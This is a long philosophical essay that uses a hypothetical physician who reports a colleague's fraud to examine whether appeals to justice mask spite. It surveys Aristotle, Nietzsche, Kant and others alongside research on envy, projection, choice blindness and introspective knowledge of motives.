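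Foot also discussed an old puzzle about whether a good act shows more virtue when it is difficult. Someone who hands in a lost wallet after a long struggle with herself seems to deserve more credit than someone who does it without a thought, but the struggle also suggests that she is less honest. Foot argues that it depends on why the act is difficult. If the finder is poor, her circumstances make the honest act harder, and doing it shows more virtue. If she is simply prone to being tempted by other people's money, the difficulty detracts from her virtue. Foot notes that we say stealing "never entered his head" when we describe a thoroughly honest person.

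By the same reasoning, if Bauer found it hard to keep her report accurate because Schmitt had humiliated her that morning, her accuracy speaks well of her. If she finds it hard whenever a colleague slights her, there is something lacking in her character. But what she lacks is complete virtue, which is a long way from having a vice. Aristotle marks the steps in between in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he separates virtue from self-control, and weakness of will from vice. Four physicians who have all quarrelled with Schmitt illustrate them:

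| State | Does she want to exaggerate the sums? | What does she decide? | What does she do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | No | To be accurate | Reports accurately |
| Self-control | Yes | To be accurate | Reports accurately |
| Weakness of will | Yes | To be accurate | Exaggerates, and regrets it |
| Vice | Yes | To exaggerate | Exaggerates, and does not regret it |

Three of the four physicians are tempted, but only one of them is vicious. Aristotle calls the weak-willed person half-wicked at most, because her decision was good. He applied these terms in their strict sense to bodily pleasures and extended them to anger by analogy. He thought giving in to anger was less shameful because anger responds to reason up to a point, like a hasty servant who runs out of the room before hearing the whole instruction. Bauer recognizes that Schmitt has insulted her, but starts planning her revenge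 before she has reasoned about what she should do.

A colleague who insists on honesty may be tempted to lie but have great self-control, or he may not be tempted at all. People often insist on a value because of what others do. An accountant who demands receipts is usually worried about other people's expenses, and the colleague may insist on honesty because he has worked for a liar.

### Is the value a disguise?

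None of this addresses the suspicion that what Bauer calls justice is revenge. François de La Rochefoucauld, a seventeenth-century French duke, opened the later editions of his *Maxims* with the remark that our virtues are usually only vices in disguise. He applied it to both values in question here. In most people, he wrote, the love of justice is only a fear of suffering injustice, and an aversion to lying is often an unnoticed ambition to have one's word carry weight.

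The Dutch physician Bernard Mandeville went further in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714). He thought that politicians had invented moral virtue by flattering people into restraining themselves, and that people practise it out of pride. He did not count even pity as a virtue. In his view, someone who catches a baby about to fall into the fire has done nothing good or bad, because the rescuer was sparing himself the pain of watching it fall.

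In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), his account of where values came from, Friedrich Nietzsche uses the French word *ressentiment* for the lasting hatred of people who cannot retaliate against those who have power over them. They took imaginary revenge instead, by inventing a morality in which the powerful are evil and the weak are good. Nietzsche says they call what they want the triumph of justice, not retaliation. This account would fit Bauer fairly well if Schmitt were her superior and she had silently endured his insults for years. But Nietzsche did not think all justice was of this kind. In the second essay he attacks Eugen Dühring for tracing justice to reactive feelings such as vengefulness, and says that staying just towards someone who has injured one is a rare achievement.

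Mandeville's claim is an instance of psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own good. Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, gave the best-known reply to it in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that people get pleasure from helping others only because they already wanted the others to be helped, just as food pleases someone who is hungry, so the pleasure presupposes a desire for something other than pleasure. An egoist can answer that the desire and the satisfaction are still the agent's own. Butler granted this, but pointed out that in this sense nobody could act from anything except self-love, and we would need new words for the obvious difference between someone who coolly works out what will benefit him and someone who ruins himself for friendship or revenge.

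David Hume used revenge as a case against egoism in the second appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Everyone admits that a vengeful man may knowingly sacrifice his comfort and safety to hurt an enemy. Hume thought it took "a malignant philosophy" to accept that enmity can override self-interest but deny that friendship can. He also argued that a love of simplicity misleads egoists. His example is a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. Tracing her grief to a hidden calculation of self-interest is more complicated than supposing that she loved the child.

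These replies refute the view that Bauer could not have acted from justice, but they do not show that she did. La Rochefoucauld qualified his maxims with "usually" and "in most people", so they are compatible with everything Butler and Hume say. Even if some people disguise spite as justice, it does not follow that anyone is really just, because the disguise only requires people to believe that justice exists. Whether Bauer's appeal to justice is a disguise depends on facts about her and on how many people who make such appeals are vindictive, which none of these writers tried to count.

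### Do people condemn the faults they have?

Sigmund Freud described two ways people might deal with impulses they cannot accept in themselves. They may attribute the impulses to others, which he called projection, or adopt the opposite attitude, which he called reaction formation. Suppose Bauer hates dishonesty in Schmitt because she is dishonest herself. This would be projection if she sees more dishonesty in him than there is, and reaction formation if she campaigns for honesty to suppress her own dishonest impulses.

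The evidence for projection is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The psychologist David Holmes reviewed the experiments in 1968 and 1978. He concluded that people attribute to others traits they know they have, but found no good evidence that they do so with traits they are unaware of having. Newman, Duff and Baumeister (1997) falsely told participants that a personality test had revealed bad traits in them. Participants who tried not to think about one of these traits saw more of it in a stranger whose behaviour was ambiguous. The researchers proposed that trying to suppress a thought keeps it in mind, where it affects how one sees other people. In a review, Baumeister, Dale and Sommer (1998) suggested that projection is a by-product of defending oneself against a thought, not a defence itself. Schimel, Greenberg and Martens (2003) disagreed, after finding signs that projecting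 a feared trait protected people from seeing it in themselves.

Even if projection of this kind is real, it gives little support to the inference. The test feedback was invented, so the participants who projected a trait had no more of it than anyone else. The feedback had only made them worry about it. A friend who notices Bauer seeing dishonesty everywhere could at most conclude that she is afraid of being dishonest.

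Students in a well-known experiment on reaction formation also acted on a value because someone had cast doubt on whether they held it. Dutton and Lake (1973) gave white students who considered themselves unprejudiced false physiological readings suggesting that they were prejudiced. When a beggar approached them afterwards, these students gave more to a black beggar than students who had not received the readings did, but no more to a white one.

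The study most often cited for the idea that zealots have the fault they attack, Adams, Wright and Lohr (1996), looked for real impulses by measuring the sexual arousal of 64 men who described themselves as exclusively heterosexual. While watching a film of sex between men, the 35 who were hostile to homosexuality became more aroused on average, and the other 29 did not. Later findings conflict. Weinstein and colleagues (2012) found more hostility among people who called themselves straight but whose reaction times suggested some attraction to their own sex. MacInnis and Hodson (2013), who used a reaction-time measure of attraction in both men and women, found no sign that hostile people were secretly attracted to their own sex. The samples are small, the measures differ, and arousal can have causes other than desire, such as anxiety. These studies don't justify conclusions about fraud and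 honesty.

There is some evidence that people who condemn unfairness are more trustworthy than those who do not. Jordan and colleagues (2016) ran economic games in which a bystander could pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. The bystanders who punished were later more trustworthy with other people's money, although the difference shrank when bystanders could also show they were trustworthy by helping directly. These results would give Bauer's friend a reason to trust her slightly more for having reported Schmitt, if the friend knew nothing else about her.

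### Can caring about one's virtue be a vice?

Perhaps Bauer did act on justice, but what she cared about was being a just person. In *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams examined a common complaint about people who refuse to do something distasteful for the greater good. His best-known example, from an earlier essay, is George, an unemployed chemist who turns down a job developing weapons even though someone keener will take it. Critics might say that George only wants to keep his hands clean.

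Williams thought that the charge of self-indulgence is sometimes fair, but only when a person's concern has moved from others to himself. A generous person thinks about the man who needs help, while a self-indulgent one thinks about how generous it would be to help him. George's refusal of the job on principle does not show which kind of person he is, because a man who hates the weapons and a man who admires himself for hating them would both refuse.

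If Bauer is self-indulgent in this way, her fault is vanity or self-righteousness, not vindictiveness. The charge also fits justice less well than most values. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams noted that kind people seldom choose acts under the description "kind" and modest people do not act in the name of modesty, but just people do choose acts because the acts are just. So one would expect a just physician to say, "I did it because it was the just thing to do." It would be more suspicious if Bauer said she reported Schmitt because she is such a just person. Even then, someone who knows she tends to hold grudges may have good reason to watch her own character while trying to improve it.

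Humility is the one value for which the inference looks almost right, since a person who announces that she is humble seems to disprove it. Julia Driver argued in *The Virtues of Ignorance* (1989) that modest people underestimate themselves to some degree, so a modest person who recognised all her merits, including her modesty, would no longer be modest. Others think modesty consists in not making much of one's merits, so a modest person could admit to being modest if asked directly. On either view, the announcement is odd because it is self-praise, which is contrary to modesty in particular. A person who says "I am honest" may be lying, but saying it does not make her dishonest.

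### Does support for equality express envy?

In politics, people draw this inference about whole groups. The economist Friedrich Hayek traced demands for equality to the discontent some people feel at others' success, and Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people invent principles to rationalise their envy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy* point out that Nozick was sympathetic to the charge against egalitarians but did not explicitly endorse it. Nozick also said that many people who share his libertarian position are filled with "resentment at other freer ways of being" (quoted in Robin 2013, *Nozick*).

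John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Nozick was criticising, thought that people who make the charge confuse envy with resentment. Envy is hostility towards someone for having more, even when her having it takes nothing from us. Resentment is a moral feeling that involves the thought that someone has been wronged. An egalitarian who is angry about a banker's bonus may feel either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on envy adds that the anger can be resentment even if the bonus is fair, as long as the egalitarian believes it is unfair. Rawls also held that envy is excusable when inequality is so great that it destroys people's self-respect.

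Part of the dispute is historical. Freud derived the sense of justice from children's envy of their siblings, and Nietzsche's theory of *ressentiment* also concerns origins. *Rawls versus Nietzsche* (2008) contrasts Nietzsche, who finds *ressentiment* at the root of all social relations, with Rawls, who does not consider envy an intrinsic part of them. But even if Nietzsche or Freud were right about the past, an egalitarian today may have learned her principles from a book. The claim that envy moves her now is easier to test. People do not envy those who have less than they do, so an egalitarian moved only by envy would object only to inequalities that leave her worse off. It is hard to explain by envy alone why a surgeon would vote to raise her own taxes.

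In *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest*, Sznycer, Lopez Seal and colleagues (2017) tested for envy directly in 13 studies with 6,024 participants in the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Israel. Participants rated statements about redistribution, such as "Wealth should be taken from the rich and given to the poor", and about envy, such as "I feel envy every day". They also reported how compassionate they were and whether they expected to gain from higher taxes on the wealthy. Compassion, expected gain and envy all predicted support for redistribution in every country, with standardised coefficients of 0.28 to 0.39 for compassion, 0.18 to 0.30 for expected gain and 0.10 to 0.14 for envy. A standardised coefficient is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in a predictor when the others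 stay the same. Its square is an upper limit on the share of the variation in support that the predictor accounts for by itself, so envy by itself accounts for at most about 2 per cent.

American, Indian and British participants chose between two tax plans, with the amounts shown in their own currencies. Under the first, the richest 1 per cent of Americans would pay an extra 10 per cent of their income and the poor would get an additional $200 million a year. Under the second, the rich would pay an extra 50 per cent but the poor would get only $100 million, because high taxes in earlier years had left less income to tax. Between 14 and 18 per cent of participants preferred the second plan. Envy was the only reliable predictor of this choice. Each additional point on the five-point envy scale raised the odds of making it by 23 per cent in the United States, 47 per cent in India and 43 per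 cent in Britain.

Some people do want to hurt the rich even if that leaves the poor worse off, but they were not reliably more common among supporters of redistribution. If support for redistribution were mostly envy, one would expect its supporters to prefer the plan that was harsher on the rich. Compassion was the only reliable predictor of whether people had personally given money or goods to the poor in the past year.

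Sznycer and colleagues also concluded that a taste for fairness has little or no effect on support for redistribution, which seems to favour the accusers. But they measured fairness as a wish for the same rules to apply to everyone and as a preference for dividing money more evenly. Neither measure shows whether someone thinks the rich deserve what they have. The envy scale may have partly measured this, since one of its statements was "It is so frustrating to see some people succeed so easily".

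Later studies disagree about how much envy matters. In *Who supports redistribution*, Lin and Bates (2020) repeated the test with 206 people in Britain and found no significant effect of general envy (0.06). They then separated benign envy, which makes people want to do better, from malicious envy, which makes them want the person they envy to lose what he has. Only malicious envy predicted support for redistribution, with coefficients of 0.13 among 304 people and 0.15 among 501.

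Neerdaels, Blatz and Crusius (2026), in *Politics of Envy*, found no such effect in two American surveys of 400 and 793 people or in a survey of more than 2,000 Germans. Envy did not predict support for redistribution, even before they controlled for beliefs about merit. Those beliefs did predict it, as people who thought that hard work leads to success supported redistribution less. In an experiment, 794 Americans imagined having a wealthy neighbour. Some read that the neighbour had become rich through hard work, and others read nothing about the source of the wealth. The first group supported redistribution less (2.96 against 3.31) and felt less malicious envy (1.64 against 2.02).

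*Politics of Envy* goes a little too far in presenting this as evidence that beliefs about merit, and not envy, drive support for redistribution. In the experiment, people who felt more malicious envy towards Alex supported redistribution more, even when Neerdaels and colleagues adjusted for how deserving participants thought Alex was, although deservingness had a larger effect. The story about hard work also changed both envy and beliefs about merit, so it cannot separate their effects. And all of these studies relied on people to report their own envy, but anyone who disguises her envy as a concern for justice might well disguise it on a questionnaire too.

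Suppose, though, that the true correlation between envy and support for redistribution is 0.15, about as high as the largest estimate in any of the surveys. If both follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people whose support is above the median are also above the median in envy, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Someone who accuses a person of being more envious than most, knowing only that she is an egalitarian, will hardly be right more often than a coin toss.

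### Does support for punishment express resentment?

Bauer's case is closer to the dispute about punishment, since Schmitt may lose his job if Bauer reports him. *The Retributive Sentiments* (Kelly, 2020) describes the retributive theory as the view that justice requires culpable wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing. Critics since Nietzsche have suspected that people who believe this want to see someone suffer and have found a respectable reason for wanting it.

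In *The Moral Worth of Retribution* (1987), the legal philosopher Michael Moore admits that the urge to punish may come from fear, envy, cruelty or self-deception, and that a judgement is suspect if it rests on such emotions. He responds by looking for a better emotion that supports the same judgement. He asks readers to imagine having done what Richard Herrin did in 1977, when he killed his sleeping girlfriend, Bonnie Garland, with a hammer. Moore hopes that he would feel "guilty unto death" and think he deserved to suffer. This feeling cannot be resentment of someone else, because he is judging himself. And if he would deserve punishment for such an act, it would be condescending to hold other people to a lower standard.

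The test is useful for anyone who suspects that she applies her principles only to her enemies, but it has weaknesses. Nietzsche thought that a guilty conscience is cruelty that people turn on themselves when they can no longer turn it on others. If so, guilt is no purer a source than resentment. Moore answers that some guilt is neurotic but that guilt over a real killing need not be. Guilt also may not support retribution in particular. A guilty person may want to confess and make amends, and may believe she owes this to her victim, without believing that her own suffering would be good in itself.

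Emotions can also mislead people towards mercy. According to Clark's *Against Retribution*, Moore dismisses sympathy for disadvantaged offenders as "moral hallucinations". Clark replies that the sympathy is a response to the many real causes of crime that lie outside the offender. They cannot settle this by asking which feelings are nicer, because a kind feeling can rest on a mistake and an unpleasant one may be a response to a real wrong.

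An experiment by Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) suggests that anger is hard to separate from a concern for justice in practice. Participants watched a film of a boy being beaten up and then judged unrelated cases of people who had harmed others. The angrier the film had made them, the more severely they wanted to punish these people, but only if they had learned that the boy's attacker went free rather than being punished by a court. Their severity was unfair to people who had nothing to do with the boy. Yet the effect of their anger depended on whether justice had been done, which one would not expect if they simply wished to hurt people.

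Bauer can apply Moore's test to herself by imagining that she billed for treatments she did not attend and that a colleague found out. If she thinks the colleague ought to report her, then her belief that fraud should be reported does not depend on disliking Schmitt. But she may not have acted on that belief. A physician can sincerely believe that all fraud should be reported, yet report Schmitt's false bills promptly and never report those of three friends.

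### What premise is missing?

In *The Aptness of Envy*, Walters reconstructs the envy charge as the first premise of a debunking argument, that someone believes in equality only because of envy. The conclusion that her belief is unjustified requires a second premise, that envy is a poor guide to the truth about justice. Walters grants that envy lies behind some demands for equality but disputes the second premise. He thinks envy can be fitting when people lack goods on which their standing among their peers depends, and that it may then alert them to a real injustice.

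To conclude that Bauer is vindictive, the friend must assume that a person who acts on justice in circumstances like hers would probably not have done so without a lasting disposition to pursue grudges. This is a much stronger causal premise, though the friend needs no premise about whether Bauer's beliefs are true. To conclude only that the colleague who insists on honesty is tempted, it would be enough to assume that people who feel no temptation seldom insist on it. Both premises are claims about how often certain motives occur together, and neither follows from the meaning of "justice" or "honesty". Psychologists have measured this mostly for envy, where the connection is too weak to show much about any one person.

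The friend could make a better case by looking at when Bauer appeals to justice. If she has let similar frauds pass and objected only when the culprit had insulted her, her grudges explain the difference better than justice does. But then the friend is relying on the occasions when she did not act on justice, and this pattern would count just as much against her if she had never mentioned justice.

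## Can people tell by looking inward why they acted?

Dr Bauer might reply that she already knows why she sent the report, so her friend has no need to study her record. She would be claiming to know her motive by introspection, that is, by attending to her own mind rather than observing her conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection can reveal a motive, and psychologists have found people confidently giving reasons that cannot fully explain what they did.

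### Kant on the hidden heart

The best-known doubts are Kant's. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), now usually called the *Groundwork*, he wrote that experience can never establish "with complete certainty a single case" in which someone acted purely from duty. Even when we examine ourselves as sharply as we can and find only duty strong enough to have moved us, Kant thought, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause, because we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have. He repeated the claim twelve years later in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he called the depths of the human heart unfathomable.

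Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, finds two obstacles in these passages. One is that introspection does not reach the ground of a person's maxims, so Bauer could not observe her underlying character however honest she was. The other is that people deceive themselves about how pure their motives are. Ware considers self-deception the greater threat because it can also distort any method Bauer uses instead of introspection.

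Kant denied only that anyone can be certain, and Bauer's friend is not asking for certainty. His remark about flattery is more damaging, because it implies that Bauer will mostly err in her own favour. Ware points out that Kant thought people could be wrong in believing that they acted from duty, but did not think their bad motives were hidden from them. On that view Bauer could trust herself if she found spite, and nobody would wrongly conclude that they had acted from a bad motive. This is hard to believe, because if she felt a rush of pleasure when the hospital suspended Schmitt, she might easily conclude that she had reported him for that pleasure, even if it had played no part in her decision.

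Kant nevertheless held that everyone has a duty to know themselves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he called this the first command of all duties to oneself, and said it means knowing whether one's heart is "good or evil" and whether the source of one's actions is pure. This looks inconsistent with his belief that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Ware answers that the duty is to pursue self-knowledge, which one can do without ever fully attaining it. The duty is also useful, because people who readily admit that human beings are selfish tend to judge their own case more leniently.

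In the *Religion*, Kant proposed looking at conduct instead of looking inward. Suppose Bauer decided three years ago to stop pursuing grudges. She can compare her conduct since then with that decision, and if it has steadily improved, she may conjecture that her disposition has improved too. Kant saw that she would still not know how firm the new disposition is, since perhaps nobody has seriously provoked her. It is also unclear how long a record she would need, and someone who reforms a week before her death has no time to build one. Later in the *Religion*, he suggested that a person should imagine her whole life, including the years before she reformed, before a judge. The judge can then see how much has changed, which may be obvious even after a short time.

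An act can also fit several maxims. Messina (2013), in *Kant and the Priority of Self-Knowledge*, illustrates this with Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who gives his last twenty roubles to the family of a dead drunkard. Another character suspects he was trying to hire a prostitute. Raskolnikov knows this is false, but he cannot tell whether he gave the money out of sympathy or guilt over the murder. Onora O'Neill considered, but eventually rejected, narrowing the possibilities by considering the maxims a person consciously had in mind as well as what she did. With this approach, Bauer could ask what she was telling herself while she wrote the report.

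Ware objects that Bauer has to decide what each of her own acts shows, and she has an interest in the answer. For example, she has to decide whether she had her neighbour's car towed because of a grudge or to keep the road clear for ambulances. If she tends to flatter herself about her motives, she will read her record in the same flattering way. Imagining a judge does not prevent this if she also decides what the judge concludes, so the method allows the self-deception it was supposed to avoid.

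To solve this, Ware turns to Kant's account of conscience. Kant believed that a person can be mistaken about what her duty is, but not about whether she has put the matter to her own judgement. Ware applies this to self-knowledge. Bauer's evidence about her past may be distorted, and she can never be sure it is true, but she can know whether she has sincerely examined it. A clear conscience, in this sense, is a person's conviction that she has appraised her life with due care, and Ware thinks this gives her enough confidence to keep trying to improve.

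It gives her friend rather less, because although Bauer can hardly be wrong about having spent an evening thinking over her quarrel with Schmitt, she can be wrong about whether she thought about it fairly. A person can go over her conduct for hours and hurry past the same awkward moment every time. Ware treats how carefully Bauer examined herself as secondary to her awareness of having done so, but her friend needs to know how careful she was. On Ware's account, Bauer can truthfully say "I have asked myself, and I'm not lying to you" and still be mistaken.

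### What looking inward might consist of

Whether Bauer is likely to be mistaken depends on what people do when they look inward. According to the oldest account, they observe their minds much as they observe the world. John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense", and the twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong compared introspection to a process by which the mind scans itself. If this is right, Bauer should know more about her motives than anyone else does, because only she can observe her mind this way. She might still make mistakes, as people do when they look at things in poor light.

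Even a good scanner might detect only that Bauer is angry with Schmitt and would like to see him disgraced. A motive is a desire that moved her to act, and she can't see that it did so by inspecting the desire, just as one can't see that a burnt match started a fire by inspecting the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty for beliefs and desires in general. A state counts as a desire partly because of what it disposes a person to do and feel, and the person does not seem able to observe these dispositions just by attending to them. Bauer also has to rely on memory as well as attention, because her friend is asking about something that happened weeks ago.

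Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), rejects the idea that people know their own attitudes by observing them inwardly. He builds on Gareth Evans's observation that someone asked whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about world politics, not about herself. Moran holds that people can usually answer questions about their attitudes by deliberating about what to believe, want or intend. On his view, they speak with authority because they make up their own minds, not because they observe them well. McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, quotes him as saying that what a person thinks about something is "his business", meaning that it is up to that person.

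If Bauer answers her friend as Moran describes, she will consider the reasons for reporting Schmitt. He was taking money for treatments he never gave, which is a good reason to report anyone. She will then say, immediately and without consulting any evidence about herself, that she reported him because he was committing fraud. She can say with authority what she now believes and whether she intends to give evidence against him, but she can no longer decide what moved her three weeks ago. A physician who sent the report out of spite could deliberate just as Bauer does and reach the same answer. Critics have raised the same problem about beliefs, since someone who thinks about world politics to find out whether she expects a war may form a new opinion instead of discovering the one she had.

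McGeer's own view is close to Moran's. She agrees that people shape their minds and do not merely report on them, but she thinks that they often have to work at living up to what they have concluded, and that a person can reason herself into deep self-deception. She contrasts this with the Reverend Farebrother in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who loves Mary Garth but pleads with her on behalf of a younger rival, Fred Vincy. When Fred starts gambling again and is about to lose her, Farebrother is tempted to let him. He resists because he knows the temptation is there and takes precautions against it. On Moran's account, someone who has to manage his own inclinations like this is to some degree alienated from them. McGeer thinks Farebrother is admirable, and he would surely be better than most people at noticing his own grudges.

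Quassim Cassam is more interested in knowledge of character than in knowledge of passing thoughts. In *Knowing Yourself* he calls knowledge of one's character "substantial", meaning, among other things, that it takes effort, that one can get it wrong, and that it may clash with how one likes to think of oneself. His example is Woody, whose desk is always tidy and who quarrels with his children about their bedrooms. Woody feels dismay and irritation when he pictures those bedrooms or remembers leaving his desk in a mess. He infers from these feelings that he cares about tidiness, and from how much he cares that he is fastidious. Woody has his feelings as evidence, while his friends have only his words and behaviour, but he still has to work out what those feelings mean.

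The same feeling can have different causes. Cassam discusses the narrator of Proust's novel, who believes he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has left him and is overcome with anguish. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took the anguish itself to be knowledge of his love. Cassam replies that it is only evidence, because a man may also feel anguish when he loses someone he depends on but does not love. Similarly, if Bauer feels pleased whenever she pictures Schmitt clearing his desk, she may be feeling spite, or relief that the fraud is over. She could test which by picturing him repaying the money and keeping his job. On Cassam's account, she can discover that she is vindictive, but only if she knows what vindictiveness is and what counts as evidence of it. He also expects people to be less reliable about their character than about their emotions.

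Peter Carruthers went further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He proposed that people have a single system for working out what anyone is thinking, which evolved for understanding others and which they later began using on themselves. It works from what a person perceives, which in her own case includes the words she hears in her head, her mental images and her bodily feelings. If Bauer remembers the sentence "this is theft" going through her mind while she typed, she will probably take it as a sign that she was acting from duty. But she may have been rehearsing what she would tell the committee. Carruthers therefore predicts that she will misjudge herself in much the same way as an observer with the same information would, even if her answer feels to her like plain fact.

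Moran and others object that a rational person does not normally have to interpret herself as she would a stranger, and that something has gone wrong when she does. That seems right about many beliefs and intentions. Bauer, for example, needs no evidence to know that she intends to go home at six. The objection is less convincing about motives, because people quite often wonder why they acted as they did. People may know different parts of their minds in different ways.

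### Can people name what influenced them?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson compared people's explanations of their own acts with strangers' guesses in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review of their own and other people's experiments. The explanations should be better than the guesses if people observe the causes of their acts, but much like them if people interpret themselves with the same ideas they apply to everyone else.

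In the most famous of these, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed cases with more at stake. John Darley and Bibb Latané had let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Participants in such experiments insisted that the other witnesses had not affected what they did.

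The comparison with strangers came from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Students read about a woman applying for a job and judged how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she was. Some students read that she was attractive, for instance, or that she had spilled coffee at her interview, and others did not. The researchers could therefore compare each detail's actual effect on the judgements with the effect the students reported. The students were mostly wrong, except about intelligence. Other people read only a short description of the task and guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement. They gave nearly the same answers as the students and were right and wrong in the same places. Apparently the students were drawing on common beliefs about what makes someone seem likeable or clever, and were accurate when those beliefs were.

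One common belief of this sort is "she reported the fraud because fraud is wrong." The friend could have given Bauer's reason this way without asking her, and Bauer might give it herself whether or not it is true of her.

Nisbett and Wilson's critics, beginning with Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978, argued that the test was unfair. The researchers knew that position mattered because they had compared many shoppers, while each shopper saw the stockings only once. The comparison also doesn't show which shoppers were influenced by position. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right, but about 21 did. So position must have led at least eight people to choose that pair, but the other 13 who chose it may have been correct to say that position had not affected their choice.

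Choosing between identical stockings is also a poor model of a decision that someone has thought about for a week. Wilson later accepted a limit of this kind. In a 2002 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses insofar as the conscious self causes them, and that he and Nisbett had been wrong about such cases. This helps Bauer if her deliberation produced the report, but it doesn't help her find out whether it did, because her grudge might have settled the matter on the first day of a week's deliberation.

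### Defending choices that one did not make

A later group of experiments avoids Smith and Miller's objection, because the researchers know what each participant chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. In the rest, they usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

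Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions in the same way in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with 12 statements in a two-page survey on a clipboard. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, for example that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a patch of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed altered versions underneath. Two statements now had the opposite meaning ("permitted" instead of "forbidden", for example), but the ratings were unchanged. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants missed most of the reversals. 69 per cent accepted at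 least one, and about half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

They had said that governments should be forbidden to conduct surveillance, so whatever reasons they gave for permitting it had not led them to that answer. People can therefore give a sincere and sensible reason for an answer when that reason had nothing to do with it. If Bauer would have explained keeping quiet just as fluently, perhaps by saying that one should not ruin a colleague over paperwork, then her fluency in talking about justice is no evidence that she acted for that reason.

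Some participants may have noticed the switch and been too polite to say so, or assumed that they had misread the statement the first time. Others may have had no firm opinion about surveillance, formed one on the spot and reported it correctly. The failure also depends on how people attend to their choices. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant describe in detail how she had made up her mind. With this help, participants detected the switch 80 per cent of the time. Bauer's situation differs in a more basic way, because nobody has tricked her about whether she reported Schmitt, and the only doubt is about why she did.

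### The myth of the one true motive

Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* (*The Monist*, 2025), accepts these experimental results but denies that they make motives unknowable. On his view, to know her motive, a person must name one that was among the causes of what she did, and she must not have hit on it by luck. Some philosophers defend the shoppers by saying that they gave good reasons for their choice, but Hubacher Haerle thinks that giving good reasons for a choice is different from knowing one's motive for it. In an example he borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, someone signs a petition largely because she admires the man promoting it. She knows that this is her motive and that it is no reason to sign.

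Sceptics conclude from the experiments that people fail one condition or the other. The psychologist Nick Chater holds that there are no hidden motives, and that people interpret themselves and one another as readers interpret characters in a novel. Wilson and the philosopher John Doris, among others, take the more moderate view that motives exist but our beliefs about them are systematically inaccurate.

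Hubacher Haerle replies that the sceptics assume each act has a single real cause, so that if position influenced a shopper's choice, the reason she gave cannot have. He calls this "the myth of the one true motive". He suspects that people believe it partly because they think of causes as billiard balls, one for each effect, and partly because they would like their acts to be clearly good or clearly bad. Without this assumption, the stockings experiment has at least two other explanations. Position and the shopper's impression of quality may have jointly influenced her choice. Or position may have made the pair on the right look nicer to her, and she chose it because it looked nicer.

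He takes his example of an influence working through a motive from Wilson. A customer who usually orders a burger asks for a chicken sandwich because it is a little healthier. Earlier that day she had passed someone very overweight, which made her think of health. She doesn't know about this influence, so her explanation is incomplete, as all explanations are, but it isn't false.

Hubacher Haerle claims only that the shoppers may have known their motives, since the experiments fit this reading as well as they fit the sceptical one. He adds that scepticism about motives would overturn so much of ordinary life that the sceptic ought to provide better evidence. This is a fair reply to the stockings experiment, but it is less effective against the job applicant study, where students also claimed influences that the researchers could not find, and strangers guessed the same ones. If the students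 had even partial access to what had influenced them, they should have identified those influences somewhat better than the strangers did.

He admits that the argument does not work for choice blindness, because a reason for the option someone rejected cannot have been even a partial cause of her choice. He instead questions how far those results extend beyond the laboratory, since hardly anyone secretly swaps our choices in ordinary life. This is true, but the swap only made the invented reasons visible. People may invent reasons just as readily when there is no swap to reveal it.

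### Is partial knowledge enough to answer the friend?

If Hubacher Haerle is right, Bauer knows that a sense of duty was among the causes of her report. But her friend asked about spite. If every act had exactly one motive, acting from duty would rule out spite. Hubacher Haerle gives up that assumption to defend her knowledge of her motive, so even a true and justified "I did it from duty" leaves open whether she also acted from spite. To clear herself, she has to know that spite was absent, and his argument doesn't show that she can know this, because it is only about the motives she did have.

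People can know that they acted from one motive and still be wrong about whether they also acted from another. Suppose a hundred physicians each report a colleague, all of them partly from duty and thirty of them also partly from spite. All hundred say that they acted from duty, and by Hubacher Haerle's standard they all know it. If each of them then concludes that she did not act from spite, thirty of them will be wrong.

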